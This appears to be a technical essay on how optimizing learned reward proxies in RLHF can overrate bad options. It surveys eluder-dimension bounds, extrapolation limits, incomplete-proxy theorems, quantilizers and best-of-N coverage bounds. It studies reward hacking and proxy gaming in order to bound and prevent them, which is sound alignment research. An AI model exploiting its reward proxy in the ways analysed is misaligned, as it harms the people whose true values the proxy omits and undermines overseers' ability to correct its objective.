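In the example with one good option in a million, finding that some options are worth 0 doesn't determine the value of any other option until only one is left. The value of that last option follows by elimination, so the eluder dimension is 999,999, while the VC dimension is 1. If V is instead a weighted sum of accuracy and confidence, exact measurements at (1, 1) and (1, −1) determine it everywhere.

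With noisy answers, several functions will remain plausible after each round. Suppose the developer keeps every function whose squared differences from the best fit, added up over the options measured so far, total at most β. The width at an option is the largest difference there between two of the remaining functions. Russo and Van Roy prove that the width at the chosen option exceeds ε in at most

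(4β/ε² + 1) × (eluder dimension at scale ε)

rounds, whatever rule the optimizer uses to choose.

Only a limited number of chosen options can have a width above ε. If the width at an option exceeds ε, two remaining functions differ by more than ε there. On any group of earlier options on which that option depends, the squared differences between these two functions must then add up to more than ε². Their total over all earlier options is at most 4β, so the option depends on fewer than 4β/ε² separate groups. But a group in which each option is independent of the ones before it cannot contain more options than the eluder dimension. A long enough list of options with widths above ε would therefore include one that depends on at least 4β/ε² separate groups, which contradicts this bound.

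Suppose the class contains a million functions and people give yes-or-no answers that average to V. Setting β to about 34 keeps the true function in the set with at least 90% probability. The width then exceeds 0.2 in at most about 3,400 rounds per unit of eluder dimension.

If the width is small at the chosen option, the proxy can't seriously overrate that option, but it can still underrate others. Suppose option A is worth 0.5 and the proxy scores it correctly, while option B is worth 1 but the proxy scores it 0.4, based on no evidence. An optimizer that follows the proxy picks A every time, and each new answer confirms A's score.

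The usual remedy is optimism, which means choosing the option that receives the highest value from any of the remaining functions. If the true function is among them, the highest plausible value of the chosen option is at least V(x*), so regret in that round is at most the width. This is the reverse of maximizing a lower bound, and it makes sense only when trying a bad option does little harm. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that optimism is unnecessary when the objective includes a KL penalty. Refitting the proxy and optimizing it each round then gives a total regret that grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The penalty keeps some probability on every response the reference model might give, so an underrated response still has a chance of being tried.

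### Which classes have a small eluder dimension

For linear functions of d features, Russo and Van Roy prove an upper bound on the dimension of order d·log(1/ε), and Li and colleagues give a matching lower bound. The same result covers polynomials if each product of variables counts as a feature. The table shows how widely the dimension varies for d = 20.

| Class | Eluder dimension | For d = 20 |
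|---|---|---|
| Linear in d features | Order d·log(1/ε) | About 20, times a logarithm |
| Degree-5 polynomials in d variables | At most the number of terms, times a logarithm | 53,130, times a logarithm |
| Products of some subset of d signs | At most d | At most 20 |
| One ReLU unit with weights of size up to R | At least (R/4ε)^(d/2) | 9.7 million for R = 2, ε = 0.1 |

The third row shows that a class can be far from linear and still have a small eluder dimension. Each option is a list of 20 signs, and its value is the product of the signs in an unknown subset of positions. There are about a million possible subsets, but the values of 20 well-chosen options identify the right one. Li and colleagues prove that a linear version of this class would need at least 1,023 features, even if an increasing function were then applied to its output.

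When rewards are linear, learning from comparisons raises the bound only from d to d + 1 in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023). The increase comes from adding an unknown constant to the reward, because comparisons don't determine it. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) generalizes the definition to allow different measures of disagreement for past and new options.

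Preference probabilities are harder to handle, because the Bradley–Terry curve is almost flat when one response is clearly better. Russo and Van Roy's upper bound for such models includes the square of the ratio between the curve's steepest and shallowest slopes, a factor of about 10,000 if score differences reach 6 points. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) prove in *Eluder dimension* that the dimension itself can grow exponentially with the range of scores, though by their formula the growth becomes substantial only for scores in the hundreds. For models close enough to the true one, the dimension is again of order d times a logarithm.

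A large eluder dimension doesn't prove that learning is hard, because it appears only in an upper bound. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* notes that for a single ReLU unit without a separate threshold, a different algorithm does much better than the eluder dimension suggests. With an adjustable threshold, however, *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Yang and Ma, 2021) proves that any algorithm can need on the order of (1/ε)^(d−2) exact measurements to find the best option to within ε. For d = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is 10¹⁸, ignoring constants. In the paper's example, V is zero except in a tiny region around one direction, so nearly every measurement returns zero and rules out very little.

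Optimism can fail even when V is simple. Dong and colleagues consider a linear V and a learner whose function class includes every two-layer network of a certain width. Some plausible network always has a high peak in an untested direction, so the optimistic learner keeps testing such directions and needs a number of measurements exponential in d. A learner restricted to linear functions would need only d measurements.

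### Repeated human labelling

For a reward that is linear in d known features, relabelling the chosen options works, but it may take many labels. Russo and Van Roy's bound on total regret over T rounds grows as d·√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method can do much better in the worst case. Average regret per round is therefore about d/√T. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about a million labels for d = 100 and 1.7 billion for d = 4,096, a common size for a language model's embedding. These are worst-case figures, and a proxy may do well with far fewer labels if a few features account for most of the variation in value.

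Both figures rest on the assumptions that V belongs to the class and that people's answers are right on average. If V depends on something the features leave out, or if raters share a bias, more rounds won't remove the resulting error.

If the class includes general neural networks, there is no comparable guarantee of finding the best option. Relabelling corrects the proxy at the option people have just judged, but the refitted proxy may overrate another option, and this can repeat exponentially many times in the dimension. A run of rounds without a bad choice is evidence about the options tried and, if the network generalizes well, about similar ones, but it doesn't establish that the next choice will be good.

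Dong and colleagues propose aiming for a local maximum instead, an option that no small change would noticeably improve. Their algorithm trains the model to predict the value, slope and curvature of V near the current option, then uses those predictions to choose the next option. The number of measurements it needs depends on a version of Rademacher complexity for sequences, and does not grow exponentially with dimension. But the algorithm needs exact measurements, which human raters can't provide, and a local maximum may be much worse than the best option.

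Asking people only about the optimizer's choices can also waste labels. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* describes a set of ordinary options plus a few additional ones, each worth 0 or −1, whose values give the position of the best ordinary option in binary. With about a million ordinary options, 20 additional ones are enough, and a few labels for each would identify the best option. An optimistic learner never tries the additional options, because none can be worth more than 0, so it has to search the million ordinary ones.

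## Assumptions about the structure of values

Knowing the form of V can help even when the class of possible functions is enormous. Suppose the value of a meal is the value of its main course plus the value of its dessert. With a hundred of each, there are 10,000 possible meals, but the values of 199 well-chosen ones determine all the rest. Value need not vary smoothly from one dish to the next for this to work, but the assumed form must be right and the contribution of each part must be determinable from the data.

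### Features that always move together

Suppose options have two features, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and every training example has x₁ = x₂. Then x₁² and x₁x₂ are equal on all the training data. But at (1, −1), x₁² is 1 and x₁x₂ is −1.

If V = x₁x₂ and U = x₁², the training error is zero no matter how many examples the developer collects. An optimizer that can only move the features together does no harm. But if it can set them separately, every option with x₁ = 1 gets the top score, whatever x₂ is. If a low x₂ is even slightly easier to produce, the optimizer ends up at (1, −1), where V is −1. The highest possible V is 1, so the regret is 2, the full range of V.

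Assuming that V is a sum f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) would exclude x₁x₂, but it would not be enough to determine V. For example, x₁² and x₂² both have this form and agree whenever x₁ = x₂, but at (1, 0) they equal 1 and 0. The features therefore also have to vary separately in the data, at least to some extent.

### Sums of separate contributions

If V is a sum of this kind, three combinations determine a fourth:

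V(a′, b′) = V(a′, b) + V(a, b′) − V(a, b)

If U is also a sum and is within 0.01 of V on the three combinations in the data, it is within 0.03 on the one that nobody has judged.

Dong and Ma prove a statistical version for models that sum arbitrary functions of separate features, or of separate groups of features. Such a model, if it fits the training distribution, also fits a new distribution under two conditions. The distribution of each feature taken alone must stay roughly the same, though the combinations may change a lot. The covariance of the features must also be well-conditioned, meaning roughly that no feature is almost a weighted sum of the others.

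A two-feature calculation shows why the second condition matters. Let the error be g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), where each part averages zero, and let A be the average of g₁² plus the average of g₂². Suppose the features are jointly normal in training with correlation ρ. Then the correlation between g₁ and g₂ is at most |ρ| in size, so the two parts can't cancel completely, and the mean squared error in training is at least (1 − |ρ|)·A. Under any other joint distribution that leaves each feature's distribution unchanged, the mean squared error is at most 2A, so it can grow by a factor of at most 2/(1 − |ρ|). This factor is 4 for ρ = 0.5, 20 for ρ = 0.9 and 200 for ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 1, as in the example with x₁ = x₂, there is no limit.

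An optimizer does change each feature's distribution, though, because it always picks the highest-scoring value of every feature. When features take only a few values, the additive form still bounds the error. With ten independent features, each taking ten equally common values, there are 10 billion combinations. The error at a single combination can be 100,000 times the root-mean-square training error if it has no particular structure, but at most √91, or about 9.5, times as large if it is a sum over features. In the additive case, a training error of 0.01 therefore guarantees an error below 0.1 at every combination, including the one the optimizer picks, and a regret below 0.2.

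Additivity covers new combinations of values that each variable took in the data, but not values outside that data. For example, if x₁ never exceeded 1 in the data, additivity places no limit on f₁(5).

*Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues, 2023) notes that Dong and Ma concentrate on features that are discrete or normally distributed, whereas its own result allows general features whose individual distributions also change. The paper studies a sum f(x) + g(y) in which f comes from a simpler class than g. If no set of combinations of x and y becomes more than ν times as common as in training, the standard bound is ν times the total training error. The improved bound adds ν times the error in f to the total error times a separate factor for the shift in y, then doubles the result. For example, if ν is 1,000, the factor for y is 2, the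 total squared error is 0.01 and the error in f is 0.00001, the standard bound is 10 and the improved bound is 0.06.

The gain depends on learning f much more accurately than g, which they show happens under ordinary training when f is simple enough. They also assume that the class for g is rich enough to absorb the part of f's error that y predicts. In their experiments on synthetic data, images and imitation of demonstrated behaviour, neural networks were more robust to shifts in simple features than in complex ones. Both factors must be finite, a condition that never holds when a single option is chosen from a continuum. *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios* (Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) shows that low-degree polynomials can carry over to a new distribution even when the ratio is infinite, but this result also concerns average error.

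### Factors seen separately

Sums leave no room for interactions, such as a feature that is valuable only alongside another. A bilinear form does. It gives each value of one factor a list of p numbers, f(a), and each value of the other a list g(b), and sets V(a, b) = f(a)·g(b), the sum of the products of matching entries. With p = 1, V is a simple product and

V(a′, b′) = V(a′, b)·V(a, b′) / V(a, b)

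If the three observed values are V(a′, b) = 6, V(a, b′) = 4 and V(a, b) = 2, the missing one is 12. Because the calculation divides by V(a, b), small errors in V(a, b) matter more when it is close to zero. If V(a, b) is 0.1 and the other two are 1, the answer is 10, but an error of up to 0.05 in V(a, b) could put it anywhere between 6.7 and 20. The bilinear form also doesn't solve the problem of perfectly correlated data, since x₁² and x₁x₂ are both products of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂.

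*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses this form to predict the value of options outside S. It writes a new option x as x′ + Δ, where x′ is a training option and Δ is a difference between some pair of training options. If the training options run from 20 to 40, then 45 is 35 + 10. Both 35 and a difference of 10 occur in the training data, but their combination is new because 45 is outside the range. The model predicts the value of x as f(Δ)·g(x′), where f and g are neural networks.

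Their theorem needs three assumptions.

- True values have the bilinear form and never exceed M in size.
- Picture a table with differences as rows and training options as columns, divided into four blocks. The training data must cover three of the blocks, and a number κ measures how thinly.
- In the block where both factors are familiar, f and g must vary in all p directions, by an amount σ².

If the mean squared training error is at most σ²/(4κ), the mean squared error on new options is at most κ²·(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴) times the training error. κ compares the training distribution with the sum of three full distributions, so it can't be below 3. With M = 1, the factor is therefore at least 585, and a root-mean-square training error of 0.01 guarantees, at best, a root-mean-square error of no more than about 0.24 on new options.

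The experiments went better than that. The table gives average errors on goals, masses and object positions outside the training range.

| Task | Linear model | Ordinary network | Bilinear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaches a goal | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Robot arm pushes an object to a goal | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.020 |
| Robot hand carries a ball to a goal | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.147 |
| Slider strikes a ball of unfamiliar mass | 0.609 | 0.469 | 0.149 |
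| Choosing where to grasp an object | 0.143 | 0.118 | 0.018 |

The gain for pushing is more than tenfold, but reaching is a nearly linear problem and a linear model did just as well. For the robot hand, the error was still about four times that of the expert demonstrations.

The method also stays accurate only to about one interval width beyond the data, because an interval of width 20 contains no differences above 20. In one dimension it extrapolated periodic functions correctly but did much worse on polynomials. Netanyahu and colleagues attribute the success to the low p that periodic functions allow. For example, cos(x′ + Δ) splits into two products. But a polynomial of degree n also splits exactly, into n + 1 products, so training evidently doesn't always find the right form even when one exists.

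A similar limit appears in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025), where each intervention adds a shift to hidden variables. Data on a baseline and two interventions allow predictions for any weighted combination of those two, but not for an intervention that acts along a third direction.

### Networks that continue in a straight line

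Most reward models are neural networks with no such form built in. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* proves that the output of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along every ray from the origin, and that the deviation at distance t shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The theorem covers very wide networks trained by gradient descent with very small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became almost perfectly linear as soon as the inputs left the training range, with R² always above 0.99.

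Such a network can extrapolate correctly only if V is also nearly linear along each ray. In the tests, networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots, but with suitable settings they succeeded on the sum of absolute values, which is linear along every ray. Suppose a network matches the quartic example from the first section perfectly on [−1, 1] and continues outside that interval with the slope it has at the edge. It scores the option at 5 as 4.66, while the true value is −7.50. Fitting the curve inside S reduces the error at 5 only from 12.50 to 12.16.

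Even a linear V requires data in every direction. The paper proves that a network of this kind converges to the correct linear function if the training region includes a connected set that crosses every ray from the origin. A linear model with d weights needs only d independent examples, but a network can treat positive and negative values of a feature differently. If all the data have x₁ > 0, they don't determine what the network does when x₁ is negative. In the paper's experiments, holding a single feature constant or restricting some features to one sign made the errors much larger. Correlated features leave similar gaps in the data. If camels appear only in deserts during training, the network may go wrong on camels elsewhere.

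A designer who knows the nonlinear part of a computation can build it into the network, which then has to learn only the linear part. For example, the shortest distance to a point u in a road network is the minimum, over neighbouring points v, of the distance to v plus the length of the road from v to u. An ordinary network has to learn both the minimum and the addition, but a network whose architecture already takes the minimum has to learn only the addition. Graph neural networks with this design were accurate on larger graphs and on road lengths outside the training range. The paper reports similar results for two other tasks, including predicting the motion of interacting bodies, though it proves the principle only in a simplified case.

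A network's structure has to match the target function closely for the network to extrapolate well. Two-layer networks with quadratic activations extrapolated a quadratic function well, but four-layer networks with the same activations did not, because repeated squaring produces higher-degree polynomials. A designer can look up the right computation for physics or route-finding, but this is harder to do for the value of a response.

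In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general criterion. They argue that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only when its computation is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. A ReLU network is never equivalent to a curved function, even on S. On a stretch of width h between two bends, its largest error against a function with constant second derivative c is at least c·h²/16. For x² and h = 0.1, this bound is 0.00125. An error of that size hardly matters inside S, but outside S the error grows without limit.

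They also report that a learner that has recovered the exact rule is better at judging what it doesn't know. On a wave pattern whose frequency changes with distance from the centre, such a learner could answer 56.3% of distant queries from the training data alone. Ensembles of networks were confidently wrong on those queries, and methods that judge uncertainty by distance from the data rated them the most uncertain.

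The criterion is hard to dispute as a condition for being exactly right, but it is too strict as a condition for being accurate enough to be useful. In the earlier calculation, an additive proxy with slightly wrong components kept its error below 0.1 across 10 billion combinations. Data from S also can't confirm that a rule is exact, as the smooth switch in the section on analytic functions illustrates. Rocha and colleagues accept that what the data determine always depends on the assumed class of rules.

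### Assumptions about how the data arose

Noise in people's answers can carry information about options outside S. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) considers data of the form Y = g(x + η), where the random noise η enters before the function g. A rater who misjudges the length of a response, and then values the length they think it has, would produce such noise. Suppose η is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 and g is strictly increasing. At x = 1, the edge of S, the 98th percentile of the answers is then about g(2). Averaging the answers discards this information, so the paper's method fits the whole distribution of Y at each x. Shen and Meinshausen prove that the method can recover a strictly monotone g beyond the data, where ordinary regression can't, and that more noise helps.

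If the noise enters after g, as with a careless click, the answers provide no information about g beyond S. The reach is also limited in practice, since only about one answer in 32,000 at x = 1 in this example reflects g at 3 or more. The quartic example fails the monotonicity condition because V starts to decrease at 2.32. Extrapolation matters to an optimizer in exactly this case, where V has a peak that people haven't reached yet.

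Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, make a causal assumption instead. Hidden variables c and s together generate what the model observes, but the correct label depends only on c. The new case has a familiar c and an s outside the training range. They show that if s affects only a limited part of the observation, a learner can identify c however far s moves, just as a cow is still recognizable on the moon. If s can affect the whole observation, as a camera angle does, s has to stay near the training range and the classes have to be well separated.

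For a value proxy, this assumption would protect against an optimizer that changes only the irrelevant factors, s. But maximizing U also changes the factors that matter, c, and the theorems don't cover a c outside the training range or an s that turns out to affect value.

### Values the proxy leaves out

In the example with x₁ = x₂, the proxy x₁² fits perfectly even though it ignores x₂. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a proxy omits features people care about. In its model, the world has L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and V increases with each of them. A resource constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits their combined levels, and C also increases with each attribute, so more of one eventually means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum level. The proxy U increases with each attribute it includes but ignores at least one, and the optimizer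 raises U as far as the constraint allows.

If the optimization converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest level. If one were higher, the optimizer could lower it and use the freed resources to increase one the proxy includes.

That need not be a disaster, and their main theorem identifies when it is. For any level of value u, consider the states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least u. Suppose this set is compact for every u, which here means that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity within it. Then for every incomplete proxy and every u, optimization eventually pushes V to u or below, provided the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. If the set isn't compact for some u, this guarantee fails. Compactness leads to the loss because it ensures that one of the states worth at least u has the highest proxy score among them. Lowering an omitted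 attribute slightly from that state and raising an included one gives a still higher score, so the optimizer will pass every state worth u or more.

For example, let V = −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), with s₁ + s₂ at most 0, and let the proxy be s₁ alone. Each attribute has diminishing returns, and a very low level of either is very bad.

| s₁ | s₂ | V |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.09 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.09 |
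| 2 | −2 | −7.52 |
| 5 | −5 | −148.42 |

Optimizing the proxy raises V at first, because s₁ is scarce, but then lowers V without limit if s₂ has no lower bound. A developer could easily arrive at such a proxy from data. If s₁ = s₂ in every training example, −2e^(−s₁) fits V exactly and increases with s₁.

With V = s₁ + 2s₂ and the same constraint, the set is not compact, because s₂ can increase without limit as s₁ falls, and V keeps rising. Optimizing the proxy s₁ is still disastrous, but optimizing the incomplete proxy s₂ now raises V without limit. Every incomplete proxy becomes harmful when each trade-off eventually stops being worthwhile. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing value per unit of resource, falling to zero for every attribute, is sufficient for this when V and C are sums over attributes and every attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resource per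 unit.

### Remedies within the model

One remedy is to forbid the optimizer from changing the omitted attributes. If the proxy U equals V with those attributes held at their current levels, every gain in U is an equal gain in V. In the example, though, the starting state (−1, 1) already uses all the resources, so s₁ can't rise while s₂ stays fixed, and the gain is zero. The paper also acknowledges that it is hard to make an AI system avoid affecting a large set of unlisted attributes.

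The other remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. Updating alone guarantees nothing, because a system might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one before anyone reacts. The policy with the best worst case is then to switch the system off at once. A guarantee therefore requires assuming that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only to free resources for listed ones. People then list the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the value gained per unit of resource. Close enough to the current state, any efficient increase in this proxy also increases V.

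At (−1, 1), the sensitivities are 2.72 for s₁ and 0.37 for s₂, so s₁ is the right proxy until the system reaches (0, 0), where the two sensitivities are equal and V is at its maximum. Stopping there requires frequent enough checks. If the system moves from (−0.5, 0.5) to (2, −2) between checks, it passes (0, 0) and V falls from −2.26 to −7.52.

With more attributes, improvement may stop before the best state. Combining the remedies avoids this. At each step, people list only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds all the others fixed. If V is concave, C is convex, and both are smooth enough, the process converges to the best possible state.

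These guarantees require people to find the most sensitive attributes, which means comparing all of them, including the ones left out of the proxy. People therefore need to know the slope of V in every direction at the current state, though they don't need to specify V everywhere. The system must also leave them able to change its objective, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out.

### Objections to the model

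The negative result is severe because it assumes that sacrificing an omitted attribute always frees more resources. The paper's own illustration doesn't always satisfy this assumption. In it, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Maximizing revenue plus engagement gives 7.07 for each and zero for the other two, so V is 14.1. The best state is worth 20, and a starting state of (1, 1, 7, 7) is worth 16. The optimizer leaves people worse off than at the start, but only by about 2, because pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

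Floors limit the damage in the same way. If s₂ can't go below −1 in the exponential example, V ends at −3.09, where it began. The theorem proves that some floor is low enough to allow disaster, but not that actual floors are that low. It also assumes that the optimizer continues to the limit and that the proxy never saturates. A proxy that stopped rewarding increases in s₁ above 0 would not have rewarded the optimizer for going past the best state.

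A learned proxy may also underweight an attribute instead of omitting it. Suppose U = −e^(−s₁) − 0.01·e^(−s₂), which gives the second attribute 1% of its true weight. The optimizer then stops at about (2.3, −2.3), where V is −10.1. This is much worse than −2, but it no longer depends on a floor. Cutting the weight to 0.01% lowers V to about −100.

A proxy that covers every attribute can still fail if it adds a reward that V lacks. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a goal worth M through an intermediate state that is useful only as a step towards it. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy matches V except that it assigns a reward of M/20 to the intermediate state. If the delay is long enough and M is large, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays in the intermediate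 state forever and never reaches the goal.

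## Bounds when the optimizer stays near the training distribution

Restricting the search requires no assumption about the shape of V or U. If a policy chooses each option about as often as the reference distribution does, its average error will be about the same as the reference distribution's.

Let π(y) be the probability that a policy picks option y, and let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the density ratio, the number of times more often π picks y than the reference does. The average size of the error under π equals the average of w·|e| under the reference. Replacing w with its largest value gives the first inequality:

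average of |e| under π ≤ (largest w) × (average of |e| under π_ref)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the second:

average of |e| under π ≤ √(C·ε²)

Here ε² is the mean squared error under the reference, and C is the coverage coefficient, the average of w under π. C is 1 if the two policies are identical. C − 1 is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence.

Which bound is tighter depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose π picks only from one group of options, and is 100 times as likely as the reference to pick each of them. The largest w is then 100, and so is C. If one option in 10,000 has an error of 1 and the rest have none, the average error is 0.0001 and ε is 0.01, so the first bound is 0.01 and the second is 0.1. If every option instead has an error of 0.01, the first bound is 1 and the second is still 0.1.

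The second bound can also stay small when a few ratios are very large. Suppose π gives 1% of its probability to a response that the reference produces once in a million samples, and otherwise matches the reference. The largest w is 10,000, but C is only about 101, so with ε = 0.01 the average error is at most about 0.1.

Both inequalities give bounds on regret. If π scores at least as high on average as a comparison policy π*, the loss from using π instead of π* is at most the average error under π plus the average error under π*. With coverage coefficients of 100 for both policies and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2. The comparison policy also has to stay near the reference, because otherwise U may badly underrate what it does.

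### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is an agent built around the first inequality. It ranks options by U and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under the reference. A developer can approximate a 0.01-quantilizer by drawing 10,000 options from the reference and picking one of the 100 highest-scoring at random. Every option in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely and every other option gets probability zero, so the largest w is 1/q. At q = 0.01, the average error can grow at most 100-fold.

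Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her main result in terms of costs that U leaves out, such as a market crash caused by an agent trying to make money on stocks. For any cost function that is never negative, the expected cost of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of sampling from the reference.

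Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee has a higher expected score. For a cost function that is 1 at a single option and 0 elsewhere, the guarantee requires w to be at most 1/q at that option, and the same argument applies to every option. The q-quantilizer maximizes the expected score under this cap because it gives the top-scoring option as much probability as the cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the probability runs out.

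Best-of-N sampling has a similar cap. An option's chance of appearing among N draws is at most N times its reference probability, so w is at most N. Best-of-100 and the 0.01-quantilizer therefore have the same worst-case guarantee, but the quantilizer's choice is on average at the 99.5th percentile of scores, compared with the 99.0th for best-of-100.

The bound is a multiple of the reference distribution's expected harm, so it is reassuring only if that harm is small. If one ordinary action in 10,000 causes a disaster, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause one in up to 1% of its choices, and at q = 0.0001 the bound permits a disaster every time. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

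Repetition also weakens the guarantee. An agent that applies q = 0.1 separately to each of ten successive actions can make a particular sequence 10 billion times as likely as under the reference. To keep the ratio for the whole sequence below 100, it would have to choose from the top 63% at each step, which is very weak selection.

One objection to agents that aim for less than the maximum is that they might build a maximizer to do the job. A quantilizer has some protection against this. If one in a million actions drawn from the reference distribution would build a maximizer, a 0.01-quantilizer takes such an action at most one time in 10,000. This protection, too, weakens over many decisions.

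### Choosing q from a test of the proxy

The average true value of a quantilizer's choice is at least its average score minus 1/q times the average amount by which U overrates options under the reference. A developer who knows that average can calculate the q that gives the highest guaranteed value. Suppose scores under the reference are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and U overrates options by 0.01 on average. The best q is then about 0.026, which gives an average score of about 2.32 and an average true value of at least about 1.94.

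| q | Average score | Largest possible average overrating | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.025 | 2.34 | 0.40 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The best q is about 0.026. If the average overrating were only 0.001, the best q would be about 0.0033, with a guaranteed value of 2.72, so a better proxy justifies stronger optimization.

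In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) proposes setting q from a generalization bound, an upper limit on the proxy's average loss on fresh data from the training distribution. Taylor had earlier shown that under a limit on average error, the best policy is always a quantilizer. In Gillen's version, the proxy is a probability distribution over possible value functions, and the bound limits how badly that distribution predicts true value on average. The agent then maximizes its worst-case value over all value functions compatible with the bound. The result is often a quantilizer, but sometimes the agent also avoids the highest-scoring policies because their estimates are too noisy.

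The simplest way to get such a bound is to test the proxy on examples held back from training, but the number of examples limits how strongly the agent can optimize before the bound becomes useless. If a developer checks 10,000 random options and finds no seriously overrated one, the true share could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. A 0.01-quantilizer would then pick a seriously overrated option at most 3% of the time, but at q = 0.0003 the test guarantees nothing. Bounds derived from theory can be much looser. Gillen cites one that limits the error of a classifier of handwritten digits to about 16%, when its actual error was around 1.8%.

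A commenter on the post replied that almost every non-degenerate regularizer is optimal for some robust optimization problem. For example, the usual KL penalty gives the best worst-case result over a certain set of reward functions. Optimality alone is therefore no reason to prefer one method, and the choice should depend on which set of possible errors resembles the real ones. Gillen answered that this proposal starts from a bound that has an intuitive meaning and that a developer can measure instead of guess. Measuring is better than picking β or q by hand, but the measurement is still an average over familiar cases.

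Another commenter pointed out that developers will always be tempted to optimize slightly more than the bound allows. Each increase does little extra harm on average, so they may not notice they have gone too far until the damage is serious.

### Why coverage is necessary

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study what any method can achieve with a fixed reward model and a fixed language model to sample from. They measure ε separately for each prompt, as the root-mean-square error over the model's own responses. They prove that for any method and any coverage coefficient C of at least 16 that some policy can reach, there are a V, a U with error ε, and a comparison policy with coverage of at most C for which regret is at least

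¼·√(C·ε²)

For ε = 0.01, this is 0.025 at C = 100 and 0.25 at C = 10,000. More computation doesn't help.

A simple example shows where this comes from. Suppose two separate groups of responses, A and B, each have probability 1/C under the reference, and U scores every response at ½. Either the true value is ½ + ε√C for responses in A and ½ for all others, or the same is true with B in place of A. The mean squared error is ε² in both cases. The method receives the same scores either way, so it must put at most half of its probability on at least one group. If that group is the better one, the method loses at least ½·ε√C compared with a policy that samples only from that group, and that policy has a coverage coefficient of C.

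### Best-of-N

Best-of-N has a coverage coefficient of at most N, so by the second inequality the average error at the chosen response is at most √(N·ε²). With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000 it is 1, which guarantees nothing if true values run from 0 to 1.

Huang and colleagues combine this with the risk of drawing too few good responses. If values run from 0 to 1 and N is large enough compared with C, regret against a policy with coverage C is at most a constant times

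C·log(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)

The table gives both terms for C = 10 and ε = 0.01, leaving out constants.

| N | Too few good responses | Errors in the proxy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 277 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

They also construct cases in which regret grows like √(N·ε²), up to logarithmic factors, so the rise in the last two rows is not just a weakness of the proof. Even with the best N, worst-case regret shrinks only as ε^(2/3), whereas the limit for all methods shrinks as ε. Reducing ε by a factor of 1,000 therefore reduces worst-case regret by a factor of 100 and the limit by a factor of 1,000.

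If the comparison policy never makes any response more than C times as likely, best-of-N does much better, and an N of about C·log(1/ε) brings it close to the limit. This condition holds when answers are simply right or wrong. If the model answers correctly 10% of the time, a policy that samples only from its correct answers makes each of them 10 times as likely. About 46 draws then give a regret of roughly 0.08, ignoring constants.

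In practice, a developer can't determine the right N from a test set. Suppose ε is 0.1 on one prompt in a hundred and nearly zero on the rest. The root-mean-square error over all prompts is 0.01, so N = 100 looks fairly safe, but on the prompts where ε is 0.1, the error term at N = 100 is 1.

### A method that does not degrade with more samples

Best-of-N uses one number both to find good responses and to limit how far it departs from the reference. Huang and colleagues separate these in a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which samples approximately from the policy

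π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (U(y) − λ)/β)

The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. This policy maximizes the average score minus β times half the χ² divergence. Its weights grow linearly with the score, while under a KL penalty they grow exponentially. For example, if β = 0.05 and a rare response scores 0.5 higher than the others, which all have the same score, it becomes about 11 times as likely under the χ² penalty and about 22,000 times as likely under KL.

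The method has three steps.

1. Draw N responses from the reference and find the λ that makes the average weight equal to 1.
2. Go through the responses and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Return the first one accepted, or one extra draw from the reference if none is.

Extra samples only make this a better approximation of a fixed policy, so they don't increase the pressure on U. With enough samples, regret is at most a constant times

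√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

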